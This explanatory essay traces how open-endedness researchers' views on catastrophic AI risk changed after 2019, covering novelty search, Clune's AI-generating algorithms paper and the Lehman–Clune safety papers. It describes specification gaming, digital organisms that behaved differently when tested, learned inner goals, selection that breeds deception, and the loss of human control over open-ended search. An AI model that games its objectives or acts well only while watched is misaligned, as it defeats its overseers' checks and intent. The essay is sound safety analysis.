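# How open-endedness researchers' public views on catastrophic AI risk have changed since 2019

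## Open-endedness research and how to tell that a view has changed

Open-endedness is the property of a process, such as biological evolution, that keeps producing new and interesting things without a final goal. Open-endedness research is a small branch of artificial intelligence (AI) whose members try to write algorithms with that property. Several of its leaders hope that such an algorithm will one day produce general AI, roughly AI at least as capable as a person. Some of them have also warned in public about catastrophic risk from AI, meaning society-wide harm or worse, up to human extinction and the loss of human control over AI. The familiar account is that these researchers have gone from a brief caveat to alarm since 2019. To check it, a reader needs to know something about what they build and what would count as a change of view.

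Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, an essay meant to recruit newcomers to the field, compare evolution to one run of one program. The run began with something like a single cell, has produced photosynthesis, the flight of birds and the human brain, and is still producing new forms billions of years later. The programs that computer scientists model on evolution don't keep producing new forms in this way. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a set of candidate solutions, keeps the ones that score best and repeats, and after a couple of days it has usually either found its answer or got stuck. The three argue that these programs lack, among other things, a supply of new problems. In nature, trees were one solution to the problem of staying alive, and they made it possible for giraffes to live by eating their leaves.

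Human invention works in a similar way. In Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), the researcher Thomas Sheppard recalls an internship at a synthetic diamond maker that used machine learning to improve its recipes. The firm's rule was to discard any batch that looked poor. Sheppard kept analysing one odd batch anyway, and the rejects turned out to be the samples the team had needed. Open-endedness researchers call such a find a stepping stone, meaning something that seems to have little value but later makes something else possible.

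Researchers have not settled on one definition of open-endedness. Stanley's current one, in the same article, is a search that branches out and goes on making interesting discoveries indefinitely, which leaves open who decides what is interesting. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, prefer a definition that Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024, which requires the system's products to be both novel and learnable for a given observer. Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning today, every future product would eventually be followed by one that the observer would predict even worse. Learnability means that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next. Television static is not learnable, because watching it for hours doesn't help anyone predict it.

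### The maze experiment

Novelty search is an algorithm that rewards behaviour for differing from what came before, not for progress towards a goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested it on a simulated robot in a maze. Six of the robot's sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, four show the direction of the exit, and a small neural network turns their readings into movement. An evolutionary algorithm runs each network in the maze for a fixed time, scores it, copies and alters the high scorers, and repeats the process.

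Lehman and Stanley ran this procedure with two different scores and left everything else the same. One score rewards closeness: the nearer the robot is to the exit when time runs out, the higher the score. The other rewards novelty and depends on how crowded the robot's end point is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's end point, the μᵢ are the k nearest end points that other robots have reached, and dist is the squared straight-line distance between two end points. These other robots come from the current population and from an archive of robots whose end points were unusual at the time. The formula doesn't use the position of the exit. The experimenters check whether a robot has reached the exit only to know when to stop.

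The hard map has dead ends that lead towards the exit. A robot that drives into one ends up close to the exit, on the wrong side of a wall, and scores well for closeness. The route that works leads away from the exit first, so a robot that has learned only the beginning of it scores badly and leaves no descendants. A mutant would have to learn most of the detour at once to beat the robots in the dead end. Lehman and Stanley call this kind of problem deceptive and compare it to a Chinese finger trap, where the obvious move, pulling your fingers apart, keeps them stuck.

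Under the novelty score, the population does not get stuck in the dead end. The first robot to finish there scores well because no robot has been there before. Once dozens have finished there, that end point scores low, and a robot can score well only by ending up somewhere else. The population therefore spreads through the maze. Robots that complete part of the detour survive because their end points are new, and eventually one finishes at the exit.

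| Map | Reward for closeness | Reward for novelty | Parents chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

So on the hard map, rewarding closeness did no better than choosing parents at random. (The paper later reports four successes for closeness instead of three, but the conclusion is the same.) On the medium map, every run eventually succeeded with either score, but the closeness score took 56,334 trials on average and the novelty score took 18,274.

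The bottom row of the table deserves as much attention as the famous one above it. With two outer walls gone, a robot can always finish somewhere new by wandering across the empty plain, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search needs a world that limits the ways of being new. It also needs a sensible measure of newness, which people supplied here. When Lehman and Stanley counted two robots as alike if they finished equally far from the exit, regardless of where they finished, success on the hard map fell to 11 of 40 runs.

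Later experiments support the main result. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search solved a hard maze in 93 of 100 runs and a very hard one in 85 of 100, while search by objective never solved the very hard one. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), search by closeness to the goal failed on the hard map in all 50 runs. The finding is solid for mazes like these, but extending it to general intelligence is a bet, based on the argument that the more ambitious a goal is, the less anyone can predict which stepping stones lead to it.

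Giving up the objective makes a system less safe. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, people can look at the reward and get some idea of how the system will behave. Sheth and colleagues point out that people can't do this with an open-ended system, and that if the system meets the definition of novelty, it must eventually produce something harder to predict than what came before.

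### Quality diversity, AI-generating algorithms and recursive self-improvement

Novelty search ignores how good a solution is. Quality diversity, a family of algorithms, brings quality back by collecting many different kinds of solution and keeping the best of each. Sheppard illustrates this with a search for restaurants in San Francisco: ordinary optimisation returns the one with the highest reviews, while quality diversity returns the best one at each price in each neighbourhood. Pugh, Soros and Stanley's *Quality Diversity* (2016) stresses that every region of the space counts equally, so a strong solution in one niche never crowds out a weaker one elsewhere. MAP-Elites, introduced in Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), does this with a grid: the user picks the features that matter, and the algorithm keeps the best solution it has found for each combination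 of them. Cully, Clune and others used it to give a robot a stock of different gaits, so that after being damaged it could quickly switch to one that still worked.

An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, is a far more ambitious goal. Clune (2019) coined the term in *AI-GAs* for an algorithm that learns by itself how to produce general AI. He contrasted it with what he called the manual approach, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time and eventually have to fit them together. As evidence that an AI-GA can work, he cited Darwinian evolution, an unintelligent process that produced the human mind.

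Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the same. An AI-GA can start from an unintelligent process such as evolution, whereas recursive self-improvement starts from AI that can already do research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good's 1965 discussion of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could help design its successors. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that some writers apply the term whenever a model's abilities feed back into making better models, while others reserve it for growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential.

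AI can do much of the work in research without the process being recursive self-improvement in the stronger, autonomous sense. That requires the gains from one round to increase the capacity for the next, with little human direction in between. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's own model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code that staff were adding to their codebase. It also describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In 800 hours of combined work, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, as of September, agents could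 carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set the priorities, judged the results and decided what to scale up.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "bounded self-refinement" for a system that improves against a fixed outside test, which is the subject of nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed. They call a system "open-ended" only if it also rewrites its own standard of improvement, and they think the safety stakes are highest for these systems.

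### The researchers

- Jeff Clune is a professor of computer science at the University of British Columbia and a co-founder of Recursive, a company that works on self-improving AI.
- Kenneth Stanley, co-inventor of novelty search, led the open-endedness team at OpenAI and now leads the one at Lila Sciences, a company that automates scientific research.
- Joel Lehman invented novelty search with Stanley, wrote the book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* with him, and lists AI safety among his interests in Stochastic Labs' *Joel Lehman*.
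- Adrien Ecoffet led work at Uber on Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved a notoriously hard Atari game, before he moved to OpenAI, and in 2020 he wrote a paper with Clune and Lehman on making open-ended AI safe.
- Tim Rocktäschel is a professor at University College London who formerly led Google DeepMind's open-endedness team.
- Jakob Foerster leads a machine-learning research group at the University of Oxford.

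In *Open-Endedness and World Models*, Rocktäschel (2025) credits Stanley, Lehman and Clune with pioneering open-endedness research in AI. Their early papers are therefore the natural baseline for any claim about how opinion in the field has changed.

### Evidence about a view

Outsiders can learn what a researcher thinks about catastrophic risk from what that person writes, signs, co-authors and chooses to work on.

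Researchers' writing is the most detailed evidence of their views, but what they write depends heavily on the occasion. The 2017 essay by Stanley, Lehman and Soros discusses AI safety in only one paragraph, near the end. That paragraph is hopeful, suggesting that it may be easier to evolve good values in an artificial world where cooperation flourishes than to define them mathematically. But the essay was meant to attract recruits, so it is poor evidence of what the three feared. Lectures can also be limited evidence. In *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Clune tells students that he takes AI safety seriously and encourages them to do the same, which shows that he is concerned but not how much.

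A signature on a public statement is easy to date and shows that the person endorsed it, though somebody else usually drafted the text. A missing signature is much weaker evidence, because the person may have disliked the wording or never received it. Co-authors take responsibility for more than signatories do, because they endorse a whole argument, but when a paper has many authors, any given sentence may be a compromise that some of them would have written differently.

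A researcher's choice of work takes the most commitment, often years of a career, so it is hard to dismiss as talk. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a person who fears a technology may avoid it or may build it in the belief that careful people should do so first. Jeff Clune's CV, for example, lists both an advisory role from 2025 to 2026 at LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit for safe AI, and the co-founding of Recursive in January 2026.

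Maria Holt, an invented researcher, evolves robot controllers. In a 2020 paper she writes that general AI, if anyone builds it, has perhaps a one-in-twenty chance of ending in catastrophe. In 2023 a colleague asks her to sign a public warning, and she declines because her employer dislikes petitions. A year later she supplies the experiments for a paper to which her co-authors add a call to halt large training runs. In 2026 she joins a company that automates AI research because she thinks someone cautious should work there. These acts make her seem concerned, then calm, then alarmed, then reckless, although her estimate has stayed at one in twenty throughout.

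### What can change

Holt's view includes the probability she assigns to catastrophe, the date she expects, and the kind of danger she has in mind. Any of these can change without the others, and so can her willingness to discuss the risk in public.

A change in when a researcher expects general AI to arrive can be mistaken for a change in how dangerous she thinks it is. Suppose that in 2020 Holt gave general AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, and that by 2026 she gives it 80%. If she still thinks it has a one in twenty chance of causing a catastrophe, and that any catastrophe would come soon after it arrives, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2040 has risen from 1% to 4%. She has good reason to sound more worried, even though her opinion of how dangerous the technology is hasn't changed.

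The danger a researcher means by "AI risk" can also change while the phrase stays the same. Someone who worried in 2019 that an open-ended system might discover something harmful that nobody foresaw could worry in 2026 about companies racing to automate their own research. The remedies differ, since limiting what a system may explore does little to stop companies from racing. A researcher's willingness to speak may depend on their employer, the public mood or whether respected colleagues have spoken first, so they can first express a fear publicly ten years after forming it.

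A researcher's view of catastrophic AI risk changes in content when they assign the risk a higher probability or worry about a different danger. It becomes more urgent when they expect the danger sooner, and more public when they become willing to speak about it. Signing a one-sentence statement is good evidence of that willingness but poor evidence of the other changes, because the statement has no room for a probability or a date. So a researcher's first public warning in 2023 does not show that they had changed their mind, unless something they wrote or said earlier shows that they used to think otherwise.

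## Jeff Clune's 2019 paper on AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune wrote his 2019 paper mainly to persuade other researchers to work on AI-generating algorithms. A section near the end, "Safety and ethical considerations", is the baseline for judging whether his later statements mark a change. Its warnings are about one way of building AI, so readers need to know how that method is supposed to work to understand them.

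### The three pillars

Clune starts from a pattern in the history of machine learning, in which parts of a system that an algorithm learns eventually outperform the parts that people design by hand. Before 2012, programs that recognised objects in photographs relied on hand-written rules for picking out visual features. Then neural networks that learned their own features did better. Clune expected the pattern to continue until algorithms learned everything that researchers still design, and he divided that work into three pillars.

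The first pillar is architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of a neural network's parts. By 2019, search programs were sometimes finding better architectures than people had. The second is the learning algorithm, the rule by which a network changes with experience, which people normally write. In meta-learning, an outer algorithm trains a system on many tasks and favours changes that help it learn the next one faster, much as the slow and wasteful process of evolution produced animals that learn quickly. The third is the environments, meaning the tasks and worlds in which a system learns. Clune wanted an algorithm to invent these too, and he thought this pillar was the least studied and probably the hardest.

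Clune and his colleagues had recently built a small example, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET). A simulated robot learns to cross an easy obstacle course. Once it does well enough, POET copies the course, alters it slightly, perhaps by widening a gap, and trains a copy of the robot on the new version. It keeps a new course only if the course is neither too hard nor too easy for the existing robots. Robots can also transfer between courses, and a transferred robot often gets past an obstacle that the course's previous robot could not. POET keeps adding courses without anyone designing them, but it can vary only hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it will never produce a robot that swims or plays chess. An AI-GA would have to generate a far wider range of worlds, and when Clune wrote, nobody had tried to combine the three pillars.

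Most of Clune's safety claims matter only if AI-generating algorithms work, and his evidence from evolution is weaker than it looks. Any creature able to ask whether evolution produces intelligence lives on a planet where it did, however rarely that happens, so human evolution doesn't show that a similar process would usually succeed.

Steven Byrnes makes a different objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He argues that automated search is good at finding programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks. Running a learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so testing thousands of candidates would take a great deal of compute, and the principles behind these algorithms are simple enough for people to work out. If Byrnes is right, people will write the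 learning algorithm for general AI themselves, and the dangers peculiar to AI-GAs will never arise. He still expects hard problems on both routes with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

### A runaway process and a sudden jump

Clune's largest concern was that AI-GA researchers are, by definition, trying to start a runaway process that produces an intelligence superior to our own. A working AI-GA would keep progressing by itself, whereas progress on hand-built AI stops if people stop adding components.

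"By definition" is too strong, because Clune points out in the technical part of the paper that an AI-GA need not be open-ended. One given the goal of passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, would halt once it succeeded, so only an open-ended AI-GA would run away.

But Clune thought this open-ended version was more likely to reach general AI. A fixed goal is a poor guide to anything so distant, for the same reason that closeness to the exit misled the robots in the hard maze. He also saw it as an advantage that open-ended search doesn't require anyone to define or measure general AI, because people would recognize it when they saw it. This is a drawback for safety, because an algorithm that can't measure general AI can't stop when general AI appears, so someone has to be watching to stop it.

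Clune also thought that general AI could arrive suddenly. Researchers might run experiments for years with little success, then add one missing ingredient and set off an open-ended process overnight, without using any more computing power. He considered this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of much progress first, but he didn't rule out a jump when nobody thought an AI-GA was near. He saw no such danger in hand-built AI, because no amount of extra computing power would make a program that recognises images, plays Go or generates text suddenly become sentient. That contrast confuses sentience with intelligence, since a surprise would be dangerous because the new system was intelligent, whether or not it could feel.

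One reader doubted the jump in a comment on the Alignment Newsletter, in which Rohin Shah summarised and assessed new work on AI safety. The commenter expected an AI-GA to produce gradually better learning algorithms, one of which would eventually try to deceive people and fail. The researchers would then fix the problem, give up on the approach or keep to less capable systems.

This is the best argument against a sudden jump, but it holds only if the first deceptions are clumsy enough to spot and whoever spots one is willing to stop. Clune explained how a jump could happen but gave no example of one. The closest thing in his paper is an experiment with generated images that produced a rapid increase in variety but no sudden jump in ability. An innovation in one niche spread quickly to many others, as the four-legged body plan once did among animals.

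### Control over values

Clune called it a major concern that an AI-GA is less likely than piece-by-piece assembly to produce AI with values like ours, because its maker has less control. He wrote little about how the maker loses control in the safety section, but explained it in the technical part. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person usually writes the reward. In an AI-GA, the algorithm generates both the environment and the reward for succeeding in it. The maker writes only a general rule for what makes an environment worth generating, and Clune admitted he didn't know what this rule should be.

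The strongest objection is that people who train AI in the ordinary way also have less control than Clune supposed. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a training process searches for a system that scores well, and that it may find one with a goal of its own. They imagined a system that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door happens to be red. During training, "go to doors" and "go to red things" earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the system may then head expertly for the red objects, a goal that nobody wrote or could have detected from the training scores.

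This makes the two routes more alike, but they still differ. As Shah observed in the Alignment Newsletter, an AI-GA closely mirrors the situation Hubinger and colleagues describe, except that its makers intend to produce a powerful inner system with its own aims. Ordinary training might produce such a system by accident.

Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an example, though they warn that the analogy doesn't hold up in detail. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet many people decide not to have children. So evolution, which Clune offered as proof that an AI-GA can work, also produced beings that don't always pursue what they were selected for.

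### Competition that rewards deceit and violence

Clune warned that some ways of making an AI-GA succeed might also make it more dangerous. A researcher might imitate the ruthless competition of nature, in which violence and deception help creatures survive, and end up with an AI that has those vices. Building AI by hand involves no comparable struggle for survival. A researcher could also create such an AI by accident, since researchers are routinely surprised by the strategies that AI finds for maximising the objectives they set. Clune added that if ruthless competition were faster, or if people merely believed it was, some organisations would have a reason to use it despite the danger.

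Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador tried to reassure readers that same year in a *Scientific American* article, *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that AI would have no urge to dominate people because it had never gone through natural selection, which gave animals their survival instinct. An AI-GA that copied natural selection would go through something very similar, so their argument offers no reassurance about such a system and, if anything, supports Clune's warning.

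A better objection is that selection breeds selfishness only when selfishness is an advantage. Boudry and Friederich make this objection to a later argument by Dan Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*, but it applies to Clune too. People have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is in the same position as a domesticated animal as long as people control which systems get copied. POET fits this description well, because its robots succeed by crossing obstacle courses and gain nothing by harming each other. Clune also thought that designing environments for learning was more promising than hoping for an arms race between agents, so the danger he described applies to a kind of AI-GA other than the one he favoured.

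Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that breeders have also produced fighting dogs, so domestication doesn't guarantee safety. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. AI-GAs in particular face a further difficulty, because a breeder can see that a dog is aggressive, but a system that deceives well looks just like one that behaves well. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would have to be selfish before it had a motive to hide its selfishness. That is a fair answer to the claim that selection must create selfishness, but it is less help to someone whose algorithm has carried out many rounds of selection without human supervision.

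### Opacity

Clune thought building AI piece by piece was safer because people understand a thing better when they can build it. He thought an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) was more likely to produce a very large black box.

One of his own experiments illustrates the problem, although he describes it in the technical part of the paper and draws no lesson about safety from it. He and his colleagues trained one neural network to produce training data for another. The data looked nothing like handwritten digits to humans, so a person could inspect all of it without seeing what it taught. The second network still learned from it to recognise real digits, and did so four times faster than it did from real examples.

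Clune also raised the strongest objection to the concern that AI-GAs would be harder to understand than hand-built AI. Researchers already struggled to understand the neural networks of 2019, which were tiny compared with what general AI would probably need. Large enough hand-built networks may be so hard to understand that any extra opacity in an AI-GA makes no practical difference.

Clune still worried that although researchers may eventually learn how these complex artificial brains work, doing so could take many years, and the critical period for safety is around when very powerful AI first appears. He was right about that, but the same is true of AI built by hand, so of all his claims, this one does the least to distinguish AI-GAs from other approaches.

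### Suffering in simulated agents

Clune's remaining concern was for the AI itself. He saw no good reason to think that sufficiently complex artificial agents would never have feelings. For example, he thought a simulation of an entire human brain and body, down to the last subatomic particle, would probably feel what a person feels.

If artificial agents can feel, any way of building AI could make them suffer, but Clune thought that AI-GAs raised a special version of this problem. Evolution caused immense animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and an algorithm modelled on evolution might repeat this with simulated creatures, while a hand-built system wouldn't need to go through that process.

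The thought experiment is the weak point. It supports the idea that an exact copy of a human would feel pain, but it has no bearing on a small network that steers a simulated robot. Nobody knows where between the two feeling would begin. Clune stressed elsewhere in the paper that AI-GAs aren't necessarily evolutionary, because other search methods could drive the outer loop. A designer could therefore avoid the struggle for survival, but would still need to train a great many learners.

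Clune left the matter as a series of questions. He asked whether researchers should ban algorithms that cause such suffering and concentrate on AI-GAs that don't, but he didn't answer. This is the only place in the safety section where he raised the possibility of a ban.

### Why Clune published anyway

Clune concluded that AI-GAs need safety research of their own. He wanted people who work on them to stay in constant contact with AI safety researchers and ideally to do safety research themselves, and he said that every scientist in the field must take precautions. Shah regretted in the Alignment Newsletter that the paper offered no ideas for reducing the risks, which is true of its safety section.

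In the technical part, Clune makes two suggestions that might help with safety, though he proposed both mainly to make the research more productive. One is to let the environment generator draw on human data from the internet, which might make the resulting AI better at understanding and communicating with people. The other is to confine the generated worlds to a physics simulator based on the laws of our universe, so that the skills an AI learns there are easier for people to understand. Clune returned to safety a year later with Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020).

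Clune anticipated that readers would ask why he was promoting research he considered more dangerous than the alternative. He gave three reasons:

- Technological advances do more good than harm on balance, although this one might prove to be an exception.
- Society is better off knowing about the method and its risks, because it can then prepare.
- If this is the fastest path to general AI, people will take it anyway.

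Clune said that very intelligent people disagreed with his decision to publish, that he had discussed it with them at length, and that it had not been easy. He repeated the arguments from benefit and inevitability in 2026, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*.

The argument for informing society justifies describing AI-GAs and their dangers in public, but it doesn't justify recruiting people to build them, which Clune also does in the paper. He tells researchers that the field is uncrowded, that rivals are unlikely to publish their ideas first and that working in it is a way to future-proof their careers. To defend this recruiting he needs the argument from benefit, and he relies on it in the conclusion. He writes there that his call for more investment assumes that the benefits of perhaps getting general AI sooner outweigh the risks of getting it through AI-GAs. He says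 he ultimately believes they do, but he doesn't show how he weighed them.

Clune expected many researchers to find his warnings fantastical and wrote that raising them was risky for his career. He defended doing so by arguing that if there were a 1% chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid hitting Earth within a decade or a century, people would be foolish not to start discussing how to track it and prevent the disaster. His point was that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention, and the 1% was not an estimate of the risk from AI.

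Elsewhere in the paper, Clune reasons the same way about funding. He argues that even someone who gives AI-GAs only a 1% to 5% chance of being the first route to general AI should want to invest in them accordingly. By contrast, he thought a small chance of disaster warranted discussion and some safety research.

### Was it a brief caveat?

"Brief caveat" is an unfair description of what Clune wrote about risk. The safety section runs to about 1,600 words in ten paragraphs, a little over a tenth of the main text and roughly as long as his discussion of the first two pillars combined. He mentions the section in the abstract and returns to its main dangers in the conclusion. If he had only wanted to protect himself from criticism, he could have written two sentences, and he probably would not have said that his own research programme was more dangerous than the one most of his colleagues were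 pursuing.

It's more accurate as a description of how the risks affected his recommendations. He asked for more research on AI-GAs, with safety research alongside it, and didn't ask anyone to slow down. He also remained excited despite the dangers, and the paper doesn't try to reconcile the two attitudes. In the technical part, he says that creating alien forms of intelligence would be fascinating, and answers the worry that people couldn't communicate with them by supposing that both sides would learn how. In the safety section, he writes that nobody knows what values or intentions such an intelligence would have, and that it would be the height of hubris to claim certainty about it.

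The safety section omits several points that matter for any comparison with Clune's later statements. In it, he gives no probability of catastrophe. He mentions civilisation-ending harm through the asteroid, but never human extinction. His only comment on timing is that a sudden jump is unlikely any time soon. He makes no demands of governments or of companies as such, even though he foresaw that some organisations might knowingly choose a dangerous method because it was faster.

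The paper also sets no condition for stopping. Clune expected signs of substantial progress before an AI-GA succeeded, but he didn't say what those signs would be or how researchers should respond to them.

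## Papers on control and surprising behaviour, 2018 to 2026

Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune have co-written three papers about AI that does things its makers didn't intend. In 2018 they collected examples of such behaviour and treated them mostly as good stories. In 2020 they asked whether anyone can control an open-ended algorithm without ruining it. In August 2026 they ended a second collection with the warning that "the stakes could not be higher". The three papers cover nearly the same subject, and a few experiments appear in both collections, so it is fairly easy to see how their thinking changed.

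### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. Researchers who evolve virtual creatures had swapped stories of it for years, often as comic relief in talks. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected the best of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received more than 90 submissions and chose 27. A November 2019 revision contains 32 stories, and the paper appeared in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020.

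In one of the stories, from 1994, Karl Sims was evolving creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to move their joints. He wanted them to walk, so he scored each one on its average speed during ten simulated seconds. The creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, because falling let them move quickly. Some added a somersault to keep going. Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

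Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump and had to fix his scoring as well. At first he measured how high a creature's centre of gravity rose, and some creatures scored well by being tall and standing still. He then measured how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. This produced a creature with a few heavy blocks on top of a long pole, which tipped over head first and swung its foot into the air. Without jumping, it scored almost ten times better than the earlier jumpers.

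Lehman and colleagues blame the experimenters, who overestimate how well a number measures what they want. Exploiting the difference between the two is often easier than doing the task.

In another story that reads differently today, Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with harmful mutations, which required stopping them from evolving to replicate faster. He tested every mutant separately and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates still rose, because the organisms had evolved to stop replicating during the test and replicate as usual outside it. Making the test more realistic only partly helped. He finally solved the problem by monitoring the organisms in their ordinary environment and removing the fast replicators there.

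A safety researcher would now describe this as AI that behaves well only when someone is checking, but in 2018 Lehman and colleagues presented it as a story about a frustrating experiment. They were writing mainly for biologists, who tended to dismiss digital evolution as only a simulation, and they wanted to show that it is as inventive as natural evolution. Some of the surprises they reported were welcome. Kenneth Stanley was breeding pictures on a website when he noticed that the eyes of an alien face had moved down and now looked like wheels. A few generations later he had a picture of a car, which he hadn't been looking for, and the experience gave him the idea for novelty search.

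Readers took the paper in the same spirit. The humour magazine Improbable Research covered it in *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* (2018), and the lead authors discussed their strange results on the Software Engineering Daily podcast, in the episode *Digital Evolution with Joel Lehman, Dusan Misevic, and Jeff Clune*.

The 2018 text has one paragraph of about 170 words on AI safety. In it, Lehman and colleagues say their examples show how hard it is to foresee what an incentive will produce, and they suggest digital evolution as a training ground for people who design rewards for AI. In the revision, they name problems that safety researchers study, including alignment, and advise people who work on safety-critical applications to adopt an "adversarial mindset". They also cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that escapes human control,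 but don't describe any catastrophe themselves.

They may still have been worried. The year Clune revised the paper, he also wrote about runaway AI and civilisation-ending harm in his paper on AI-generating algorithms. The collection had about fifty authors and was aimed at biologists, so it was an unlikely place to repeat those concerns.

### Control against creativity

In his 2019 paper, Clune called for safety research on AI-generating algorithms but didn't say what it should consist of. He, Adrien Ecoffet and Lehman tried to do so in June 2020 in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They asked whether people can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe, and how creative the search would remain.

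Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman distinguish three things that can differ. The "ideal objective" is what the designer wants, including safety. The "explicit incentives" are the pressures the designer builds into the algorithm. The "agent incentives" are what the resulting agents come to pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentives usually follow directly from the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. But someone who hopes that an open-ended search will produce general AI might reward only survival and reproduction, guessing that intelligence will emerge along the way. They compare this designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules and must wait to see what people do with them.

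Agent incentives add another gap. Evolution gave people hunger because eating kept their ancestors alive, and in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar point in 2019 about systems that learn goals of their own, and the three authors say they adapted their scheme partly from that work.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman then argue that human beings are better for having a gap that safety researchers generally treat as the danger, the gap between what training rewards and what an agent pursues. If people directed everything they did towards having more descendants, they would have no time for love, justice or serious thought. "Nearly everything of moral worth", they write, comes from humanity having transcended the incentives that produced it. If so, a designer who ties an open-ended AI tightly to its objective may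 prevent the best outcomes as well as the worst.

They also accept the usual argument for control. A superintelligent AI told to make as many paperclips as possible might understand that the goal is trivial and still use up the planet on paperclips, because an agent's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis. So an agent could be disastrous whether it follows a rigid objective or has outgrown its objective.

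To illustrate the trade-off, they imagine two societies that want to invent a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything, including, sooner or later, better ways to build weapons. In the other, a central agency stifles progress by deciding what scientists work on and what they may tell each other.

The argument from evolution has a serious flaw because humans are judging the result by human standards. If evolution had been a designer with its own purposes, it would have had good reason to regard birth control as a failure. The paper avoids this problem by assuming, for the sake of the example, that evolution was aiming at beneficial general intelligence, but that assumption already includes the good outcome. Anyone who builds an open-ended AI will be in evolution's position, and the AI will be in ours. The AI could transcend its incentives,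 arrive at values it finds as worthwhile as people find love and justice, and have no use for people.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman acknowledge part of this difficulty. They suggest that if moral realism (the view that some ethical claims are objectively correct) is true, agents might reason their way to human-like moral judgements, but they note that philosophers dispute moral realism. Even if it is true, an agent could work out what is right without caring about doing it.

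The two societies are less troubling because few real societies resemble either. The paper gives examples that fall between them. Security researchers try to disclose software flaws responsibly, and scientists who study defences against biological weapons have to weigh secrecy against the public's need for safety information. A designer would want to know how much creativity is lost for a given amount of control, but the paper includes no experiments, so it can't provide an estimate.

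### The open questions of 2020

What they offered was a programme of research:

- **Predictability.** Run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, let the copies continue with different random numbers, and measure how far they drift apart. Biology gives no clear answer. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that human-level intelligence would probably not appear again if life started over, but later evidence is mixed.
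- **Steering.** Find out which changes to a search reliably change its products. Breeders tamed foxes in thirty generations, which is encouraging. The cane toads that people released in Australia are not: they did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were supposed to solve.
- **Morality.** Work out which pressures led humans to evolve moral values, and whether similar ones would produce agents that respect people.
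- **Interpretability.** Develop software that can explain an unfamiliar neural network automatically. An open-ended search may invent a new kind of network, and neuroscientists have yet to reverse-engineer the one that evolution invented.
- **Human guidance.** Train a model of people's preferences and use it to guide the search, since people can't judge every candidate themselves.
- **Transfer to the real world.** Train robots in one simulation and test them in a more realistic one. The authors expected many of the near-term dangers to come from agents that behave well in simulation and fail outside it.

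They also proposed a benchmark called selective discovery, in which the experimenter gives the algorithm one list of things to find and another of things to avoid. The algorithm has to find everything on the first list without ever producing a good example of anything on the second. In a simpler version, a robot has to discover as many new behaviours as it can without trying one that crashes it into a wall.

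This is a sensible test of control, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is writing the list of things to avoid. The special danger of open-ended search is that it may produce something nobody thought to list. Another proposed experiment has the same limitation. A controller would learn to translate an exact statement of the designer's goal into incentives for the search, but the authors concede that this wouldn't help anyone write that statement.

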